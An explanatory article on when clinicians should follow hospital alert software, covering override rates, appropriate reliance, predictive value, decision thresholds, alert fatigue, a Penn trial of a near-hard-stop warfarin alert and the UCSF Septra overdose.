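# When clinicians should follow AI advice: evidence from hospital alert systems

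## What it means to follow an alert the right amount

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. It runs inside the electronic health record, where hospital staff write notes, order drugs and read test results. Its most familiar form is the alert, a warning or recommendation that appears without anyone asking for it. An alert may concern an allergy to a drug the doctor has just ordered, failing kidneys, or possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. American hospitals widely adopted these systems over the past decade or so, supported by tens of billions of dollars in federal stimulus money, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). The software usually logs each alert and what the clinician did next, so hospitals have a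 long record of how clinicians respond to its advice.

Clinicians override most medication alerts, and a widely used sepsis model performed badly when outside researchers tested it. Whether clinicians should follow an alert depends on how often such alerts are right and on the downsides of responding to them. Without that information, we can't safely conclude that clinicians override alerts out of stubbornness, or that the sepsis result justifies overriding them.

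### From patient data to a logged response

Alert software applies either a fixed rule or a learned model to data already in the patient's record, such as age, weight, allergies, blood results and current drugs. People write fixed rules in advance, for example to warn about doses above a set limit when kidney function is below a set level. A learned model is a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. It produces a risk score, such as a 12% chance of sepsis, and the software issues an alert only if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones.

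Rules and learned models tend to go wrong in different ways. A rule doesn't account for anything its writers left out, so it will warn about a high dose even when the patient needs one. A learned model reproduces patterns from the population it was trained on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool trained during a dengue outbreak, which may later diagnose dengue in people with influenza or a cold.

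An interruptive alert, such as a pop-up, stops the clinician's work until they respond. A non-interruptive alert appears on the screen and can go unopened. A hard stop blocks the order, and the clinician cannot dismiss it alone. A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it or going ahead against it.

Even counting overrides accurately is difficult. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, where warnings appeared as a line of text beside the drug order and required no answer. According to the computer log, physicians had overridden 200 of the alerts and changed the order in response to the other 182. But the patients' charts showed that many physicians had removed the order and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.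 Including those cases brought the total to 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts that seemed to have worked had in fact been overridden.

### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or reject it, which gives four combinations. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge both the alert and the response in each of the 382 cases, so we can count how often each combination occurred.

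| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (13 cases) | Under-trust (15 cases) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-trust (8 cases) | Appropriate reliance (340 cases) |

In the remaining six cases, the alert was wrong and the reviewers could not judge the response. Under-trust means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, and over-trust means following wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. These terms describe conduct, as does deference, which means acting on the advice. A doctor who dislikes the software but does what it recommends is still showing deference.

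The Seoul physicians overrode 92.9% of these alerts, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of their responses appropriate. Most overrides were justified because only 28 of the 382 alerts suited the patient. But the physicians also overrode 15 of those 28, so they missed more than half of the warnings that mattered despite their high overall rate of appropriate responses. These figures may not represent all alerts, because the researchers chose 20 that physicians often overrode and left out drug-interaction warnings. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about which responses were appropriate (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

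A warning about two drugs can be pharmacologically correct but useless for a patient who has taken them together for years. Reviewers who assess overrides normally allow for this. In the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collects, they accepted reasons such as "patient has already tolerated", then checked them against the chart and published guidelines. An override is appropriate if it passes this kind of review.

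Clinicians also over-trust the software when they treat the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is safe. This form leaves no entry in an alert log. A main cause of both forms is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking.

### Starting from the person's own answer

Laboratory experiments can reveal more than hospital logs because the experimenter can find out what a person thought before seeing the advice. If we know only that a doctor and a program both called a mole harmless, we can't tell whether the doctor relied on the program.

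Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) based two measures on this point in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. The measures count only cases where the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right.

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
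- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who never changes their answer scores 0 and 1. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. In the experiment, people recruited online tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. Those who saw the advice without an explanation corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and kept 71.9% of their right answers when it was wrong.

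Doctors can be even more reluctant to change their minds. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 images of skin lesions to each of 223 dermatologists, who rated them as benign or malignant before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice was right for 19 of the 24 images, and the dermatologists knew its approximate accuracy. They switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10.0%) where they were wrong at first and the advice was right. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (85.6%) where they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

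The same data show what goes missing without the first answer. When the advice was right, the dermatologists' final answers were right too in about 70% of cases, which looks like a healthy degree of reliance. But in 2,847 of those 2,986 cases the dermatologist had been right before seeing any advice. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, where copying the software every time would have given 79%. (The study scored hesitant ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some dermatologists may have moved towards the advice without getting credit for it.)

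A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead as well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to the advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow advice more often will raise the overall score, even if they get no better at spotting errors.

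*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in this field and found that ten used the approach based on first answers. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so the dermatologists are unusual. Hospital logs seldom allow the calculation. A drug order can serve as a rough first answer because the doctor writes it before the warning appears, but a sepsis alert may arrive before anyone has recorded an opinion.

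### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

A clinician looking at an alert wants to know its positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. This value depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves unflagged.

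It follows from counting. Out of all patients, the fraction who have the condition and set off an alert is prevalence × sensitivity. The fraction who do not have it and set off an alert anyway is (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Every alert belongs to one of these groups, so:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

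Suppose a ward has 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have a condition that an alert system detects with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who don't. Staff therefore receive 114 alerts, of which 16, or about 14%, are correct. The system misses the other four patients with the condition, and they would be harmed if staff took the absence of an alert to mean that a patient didn't have it.

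The system is working as designed, but the condition is rare, so even a small error rate among the many healthy patients produces more false alerts than true ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 17% (20 of 118). Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to about 10 and raise that share to 62%. Using the original system on a ward where 10% of patients have the condition would raise it to 47% without any change to the software.

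Many people, including physicians, find this hard to see. von Felten and colleagues cite the standard example, breast cancer screening, where prevalence is 1% and the test has the same sensitivity and specificity as the alert on the invented ward. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer, but physicians asked for that figure have often given the sensitivity instead. One proposed remedy is to present the figures as whole-number counts, such as "16 out of 114", which psychologists call natural frequencies.

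Suppose two doctors on the ward, Adler and Brandt, each receive all 114 alerts and override 98 of them. Adler knows the patients well enough to tell which alerts are false, and accepts only the 16 true ones. Brandt is busy and accepts 16 at random. Since 14% of the alerts are true, Brandt would on average catch about two of the sick patients the system found and miss the other 14. Both doctors override 86% of the alerts, but only Brandt shows under-trust, and a great deal of it, so a hospital cannot identify under-trust from the override rate alone.

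*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. It separates the loss from following advice too often or too seldom ("reliance loss") from the loss from following it in the wrong cases ("discrimination loss"). Brandt's shortfall relative to Adler is entirely discrimination loss, so a campaign to lower the override rate would target the wrong problem.

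### When a response is worth making

Adler's performance is only possible if something in the chart or at the bedside separates the false alerts from the true ones. Otherwise, choosing which alerts to follow is pointless. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives the combined expected error of a nurse and a program as R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p), where R is how often the nurse follows the program, A is the program's accuracy and p is the nurse's own. For any fixed A and p, this is a straight line in R, so the error is lowest when the nurse either always follows the program or never does.

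For alerts, the choice between the ends turns on what a response costs and what it can gain. Let the benefit be the good done by responding to a patient who has the condition, and the cost the harm done by responding to one who does not. If the patient has the condition with probability p, a response is worth making when p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × cost. Rearranged, the rule is:

respond when p > cost ÷ (cost + benefit)

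*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this rule to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and writes it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + benefit/harm). If treating a sick patient early does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, and the ward's alerts exceed it at 14%. If it does only four times as much good, the threshold rises to 20% and the same alerts fall short. The rule can also be used to infer how someone weighs benefit against harm from the threshold they choose. As *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* points out, a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% but not below it is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

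At nine to one, responding to all 114 alerts gains 16 × 9 units from the true alerts and loses 98 from the false ones, a net gain of 46. Brandt's random selection gains about 6, and Adler's selection gains 144. So a doctor who cannot tell true alerts from false ones should answer all of them, even though 98 will turn out to be false. The grid of four outcomes, however, would count those 98 responses as over-trust. Guo and colleagues raise a related objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice proved correct, when the person deciding had only probabilities to go on. Judging by hindsight is useful for counting errors across a hospital, but it is rather unfair to an individual doctor.

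The calculation so far has left out the clinician's time. If each response takes five minutes, 114 alerts take nine and a half hours away from other patients. If those five minutes count as one more unit, spent whether or not the flagged patient is sick, the threshold becomes (cost + time) ÷ (cost + benefit), which is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Alerts with a 14% chance of being right are then no longer worth answering. Time is worth more on a crowded shift, so an alert worth answering on a quiet morning may not be worth answering on a busy night. The threshold also depends on the response. A glance at the chart is far less burdensome than a course of antibiotics, and it may settle whether the antibiotics are needed. The basic threshold rule omits this intermediate step because it assumes that no further test is available.

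False alerts also do harm later, because overriding them can become a habit, and the clinician then overrides true warnings too. This lasting fall in appropriate responses after exposure to many alerts is called alert fatigue.

Engineers and psychologists had described both kinds of failure in other industries well before most hospitals had alerts. In a 1997 review of automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm had not considered how rare the hazard was. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treated misuse and disuse as two forms of inappropriate reliance, and argued that people's trust should match what the automation can actually do. What a hospital alert can do depends partly on the ward. A nurse who moves from the ward with 10% prevalence to the one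 with 2% uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but should believe its alerts less than a third as often.

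## Medication alerts that are mostly overridden

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software uses a table of interacting pairs to check the new drug against each drug the patient already takes. It compares the ingredients with the patient's recorded allergies and searches the active orders for the same drug or a closely related one. It also checks the dose against limits that can depend on age, weight and kidney function. If any check finds a possible problem, the software shows an alert, often just as the doctor signs the order.

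Hospitals commonly buy the tables behind these checks from specialist companies. A table built for every customer leaves out much of what a doctor knows about one patient. For example, if a patient once reacted to a pill combining oxycodone and acetaminophen, their allergy list may include the combination, and an order for plain acetaminophen then triggers a warning. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers overrode 99 allergy warnings about acetaminophen, only 10 of which concerned an allergy recorded to acetaminophen alone.

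Interaction rules have similar gaps. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Half were for a newer blood-thinning pill combined with an injected heparin, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The software checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so it also flagged patients whose doctors had switched them from one to the other. Other false alerts arose because the rules didn't account for the patient's QT interval, a measurement from the heart's electrical trace. Some drug pairs lengthen this interval, which can lead to a fatal heart rhythm, but the danger depends on how long it was before.

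Hospitals can trim medication alert rules, and Brigham and Women's had spent years doing so in a records system it built itself. In May 2015 it moved to a commercial system that lacked those adjustments, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

### What an override rate counts

In one of the largest studies of how prescribers respond to medication alerts, Nanji and colleagues found that outpatient providers in the Boston area overrode 52.6% of them. The study covered more than 157,000 alerts on over 2 million orders from 1,718 providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*.

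Most other studies found higher override rates. In the 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8%. Even for this one type of alert, rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

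Override rates vary partly because researchers count different alerts. The lowest rate in the 2020 review, 46.2%, comes from a later study by Nanji and colleagues, this time of inpatients. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* gives 73.3% for the same study. The 73.3% covers allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, whereas the review lists the 46.2% against six types of alert. Rates also depend on how researchers define an override. The count in Seoul rose sharply when Park and colleagues included orders that physicians had removed and then re-entered.

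Systems also differ widely in how often they interrupt. The Boston outpatient software issued about 8 alerts per 100 orders. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 323 alerts per 100 inpatient orders in Saudi Arabia, where prescribers overrode 95% of alerts.

Override rates can also vary within one hospital. In a study included in the 2020 review, Ahn and colleagues found that physicians overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards. The pressure of emergency work may not fully explain this difference. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, emergency staff accepted 72 of 75 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs.

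Prescribers in all specialties accepted 1,479 of those 2,361 painkiller alerts (63%). They accepted 912 of 949 alerts (96%) when the patient had not taken such a painkiller before, and 567 of 1,412 (40%) when the patient had. Some of that earlier use may have followed an override of the same alert, so the two groups aren't cleanly separate. Still, the figures are consistent with prescribers taking the warning seriously until there is evidence that the patient tolerates the drug.

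### Which overrides were right

Nanji and colleagues reviewed 600 of the outpatient overrides and judged 53% appropriate, but this share varied widely by alert type. The table below uses figures from the 2020 review. Its last column is an estimate, calculated from the first two, of how many of every 100 alerts ended in an inappropriate override.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
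|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Switch to a preferred drug on the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug–drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. By the reviewers' standards, they handled most allergy alerts soundly but trusted most kidney alerts too little.

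The figure for interaction alerts is much less certain. Slight and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, covered the same years (2009 to 2011) and found nearly the same override rate, 60%. Their reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the study by Nanji and colleagues. By those figures, about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts ended in an inappropriate override, rather than 53. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (kappas of 0.84 and 0.89), but that mainly shows that they applied their own study's criteria consistently, not which study's criteria were better.

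O'Sullivan and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, with rates of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90% between studies. Some researchers use a different test. At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so they were evidently willing to take advice about drug interactions from someone who had looked at the patient's case and rarely recommended a change.

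Evidence of under-trust is more consistent for kidney alerts. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a normal dose can build up to a harmful level when the kidneys work poorly. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts and that only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. In the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, 2.2% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate.

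The share of kidney-alert overrides that are appropriate depends on the rules behind the alerts. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's, it was 27% under the old home-built system and 87.5% under the newer commercial one. Unlike the old system, the commercial one also issued warnings about potassium and magnesium supplements. These made up about half of the overridden kidney alerts, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that prescribers had become better at judging kidney warnings, because the new system gave them many more that they could safely reject.

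Maximum-dose alerts pose a similar problem in intensive care, where patients often need unusual amounts of a drug. Researchers judged almost 90% of overrides of these alerts appropriate, and insulin was the drug most often involved, according to *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website.

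### Harm after an override

Only a few studies have tracked what happened to patients after an override. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The researchers identified seven adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug) and found that these were more likely after mistaken overrides.

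In a later study in the six Boston units, reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They then looked for harm in the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug and found 56 definite or possible adverse events. The rate was 16.5 per 100 overridden alerts when the override was inappropriate and 2.74 per 100 when it was appropriate.

That sixfold difference suggests that the expert judgments identified the more dangerous overrides, but it probably overstates how much harm the overrides caused. The reviewers thought something other than the drug might have caused 52 of the 56 events. Most of the serious events were long QT intervals, and the reviewers had considered the patient's starting QT interval when they judged the override. Patients who started with a long interval were therefore more likely to have their override called inappropriate, and more likely to cross the threshold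 for an adverse event whatever the doctor did. One patient who died after a cardiac arrest had arrived at the hospital with an interval already above that threshold. The study also had no comparison group of patients whose doctors followed the alert, so it can't show how much harm following the alerts would have prevented.

### Why clinicians stop responding

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but they use the term to mean different things. One is overload, in which clinicians with too much work or too many alerts lack the attention to pick out the useful ones. Another is desensitization, in which clinicians gradually stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. Clinicians may also override alerts because they have learned that the alerts are seldom right. Lighter workloads would help with overload, and a new design might restore attention to a familiar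 alert, but neither would make an inaccurate alert worth following.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitization in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data covered three and a half years and included about 326,000 interaction and allergy alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

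Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments accepted alerts about as often as their colleagues. For reminders, the likelihood of accepting any given one fell by 30% with each additional reminder in an appointment. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year.

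To test desensitization, the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are a small sample, but the results don't support the idea that clinicians accept an alert less often just because it is familiar.

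The drop in acceptance as reminders increase is consistent with overload, but it may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a clinician has time to act on only one reminder per appointment, however many appear. Going from two reminders to three would then cut the acceptance rate by a third, and going from three to four would cut it by a quarter, even though the clinician was acting on just as many reminders as before. Those drops are close to the 30% that Ancker and colleagues found.

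Overrides of repeated alerts are also ambiguous. When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. They may have stopped reading the alerts, or they may have settled the question the first time and seen nothing new in the later ones. The records don't show which, because nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate.

The study provides less evidence about drug alerts in general than about reminders, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, leaving hardly any room for the rate to fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely on the advice more because they have less training in pharmacology. It is unknown whether the additional acceptances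 were good decisions.

Several findings support the idea that clinicians are responding to a low hit rate. Ancker and colleagues point to probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is right. If one alarm in twenty is real, people respond to about one in twenty. The habit is understandable but has the same weakness as Brandt's random selection on the invented ward. The general practitioners in *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies, doubted the accuracy and relevance of many alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one person whose hospital had no effective alerts told interviewers, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". That person would have a high override rate without having alert fatigue.

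Cho and colleagues found that clinicians who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. This suggests fatigue, particularly as most of the overrides they sampled were inappropriate. But the clinicians who received more alerts may also have had different patients or more repeated alerts, and a comparison between clinicians can't show whether any clinician's override rate rose over time.

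In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one stated how it measured alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that override rates can point to the wrong problem. Clinicians who dismissed alerts out of fatigue would probably dismiss all types at similar rates. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode interaction alerts less often than several other types, yet those overrides were among the least appropriate. This suggests clinicians read the interaction alerts but underestimated the danger, perhaps because the alerts explained it badly. Cutting the number of alerts would do little to fix this and might remove some that patients needed.

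The proposed measure of alert fatigue is a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. By this measure, a doctor who correctly rejects 95% of alerts from the first day would show no fatigue. But a doctor who used to catch most of the true warnings and now misses half of them would show a lot of fatigue, even if the override rate had barely changed. Nobody has yet validated the measure. It would also take a lot of experts' time, because they would have to review responses repeatedly, and the dispute over interaction alerts shows how much the result can depend on the experts' criteria.

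### Effects on prescribing and on patients

Alerts that clinicians mostly override can still change many prescriptions. In the Boston outpatient study, nearly 75,000 alerts were not overridden. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies that compared prescribing with and without particular alerts, and 58 (84%) reported an improvement.

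The better-controlled studies were less favourable. Eight of the 13 randomized trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that followed prescribing over time or compared it before and after an alert began. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. The randomized trials also had weaknesses, and only two clearly concealed in advance which group each participant would join. Bell and colleagues counted favourable results without combining effect sizes, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. They also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish successes.

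Results also varied by type of alert. Among the studies that allowed each type to be judged separately, interaction alerts improved prescribing in five of ten, and alerts about unsafe dose ranges did so in six of seven. All four studies of allergy alerts found a benefit. Prescribers often rightly override these alerts, but a few true warnings can prevent serious errors even when most are false. Many of the studies tested a small number of alerts written for a specific hazard, so their results may not apply to a vendor's full set of rules.

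Evidence that medication alerts improve patient outcomes is limited. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a note on the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, said that medication alerts "have yet to improve clinical outcomes". Bell and colleagues found 11 studies that reported such outcomes, and seven showed a benefit, including fewer falls, less kidney damage and shorter hospital stays. Two of the seven were randomized trials. One tested drug interaction alerts tailored to intensive care and found that patients spent less time in intensive care; the other found a lower risk of injury.

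Of the remaining four studies, two found no significant effect. In the third, surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics, though the researchers still considered the rate acceptable. The fourth was a randomized trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately.

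## A blocked order in Philadelphia and an ignored alert in San Francisco

That last trial dealt with the interaction between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim or Septra. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, so the interaction was a strong candidate for a forceful alert. Brian Strom, who led the trial at the University of Pennsylvania, called it one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

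Three years after the trial's results came out, a hospital in San Francisco gave a teenager about 39 times the correct dose of the same antibiotic. A doctor and a pharmacist had each dismissed a warning about the dose with a click. In Philadelphia, getting past the alert had usually taken a phone call, and some patients had gone without drugs they needed.

### Blocking the order

Before the trial, pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some kept prescribing the pair. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a stronger measure, a new alert. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the alert or the usual phone call.

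The alert was a pop-up that blocked the order. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that it described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the clinician had to phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could also get past the alert by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. The alert was not quite a hard stop, because this option didn't require a pharmacist, but clinicians used this option for only seven alerts.

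The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of the 148 control-group orders that would have set off the alert (13.5%). Only 55 clinicians set off the 194 alerts, far fewer than the size of the trial suggests, but the gap remained large after the researchers allowed for repeated alerts to the same clinician.

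A pharmacist may not have phoned within ten minutes, in which case the measure understates what the usual practice achieved. It also misses anyone who ordered the drug again an hour later, as physicians in Seoul often did. Desired responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board had asked for monthly checks on whether the alert was keeping patients from treatment. The checks found four patients whose treatment had been delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, should have received it as a preventive but did not. The other two started warfarin one day and three days late. The board considered these cases serious enough to end the trial after six months, about a month early.

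These patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays would explain, so the board acted on the risk of harm rather than evidence of it. The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had necessary treatment delayed. Whether the alert's benefit justified these delays depends on how much bleeding it prevented, which the trial didn't measure. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require reviewing the records of the patients who received both drugs.

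The board had originally objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it doubted whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

The threshold rule from the first section helps explain what went wrong. A mistaken pop-up takes a few seconds of the doctor's time, but a mistaken block keeps the patient from getting the drug until someone gets past it. A block therefore has to be right more often than a pop-up to be worth using. This warning was well founded, but some patients need both drugs. After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacists' phone calls, and about 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

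The alert's wording may have made matters worse. It mentioned phoning the pharmacy only for clinicians ordering the antibiotic. Those ordering warfarin saw an instruction to stop the antibiotic so that their order would go through. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

The same group also tested a gentler alert, which warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either the software vendor's passive alert or a customized one that they had to answer. Clinicians responded as desired to 25% of the customized alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560), a difference that chance could easily explain, so requiring an answer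 had no detectable benefit.

Entering a justification can become as automatic as clicking through an alert. An eye doctor told the magazine EyeWorld (2017) that they always enter "Benefit outweighs risk" for an alert that requires a justification.

The two trials differed in more than whether the alert blocked the order or asked a question, so they don't establish that blocking works and asking does not. They involved different second drugs, and a doctor may find it easier to replace an antibiotic than a painkiller, or the reverse. One control group had phone calls and the other had passive alerts. Separating the effect of the design from the effect of the drugs would require a trial that randomized clinicians to a block or a question for the same pair of drugs.

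### From one pill to 39

The San Francisco overdose happened in 2013 at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, then head of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed it for his book *The Digital Doctor*. The patient, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, had come in for a colonoscopy. Septra was one of his regular medicines, and he should have received one 160 mg pill.

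Doctors often order children's drugs in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the boy's doctor had first ordered the Septra that way. A pharmacist asked her to change the order to 160 mg, as Salber recounts in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. She typed 160, but the screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight and calculated a dose of 38½ pills, or one for every kilogram he weighed.

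Accounts differ on why the screen was in the wrong unit. Salber describes a setting that kept whichever unit the doctor had used last, while EyeWorld describes a default for children who weigh less than 40 kg. Both could be true if the default set the unit for the first order and the second order kept it.

When the doctor signed the order, a pop-up warned of an overdose. She had a long list of unfinished tasks, assumed the warning was another irrelevant one and dismissed it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). The order went back to the pharmacist, who also saw a warning and dismissed it.

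Neither of them had much reason to expect this alert to be different. Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, puts the monthly number of pop-ups at UCSF at 30,000 for doctors and 160,000 for pharmacists. The system could not mark a grave error differently from a trivial one, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Seegert's (2015) account of a talk by Wachter. Both dismissals were understandable, but they were under-trust because the warning was right.

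A pharmacy robot then packed the pills. The director of UCSF's robot program said the robots had worked for five years with 100% accuracy, according to KQED. The robot was arguably accurate this time too, since it supplied what the order specified. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), a surgeon who blogs under that name, argues in *The downsides of automating health care* that a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills by hand would probably have questioned them. If so, automating the counting also removed an unrecognized safety check.

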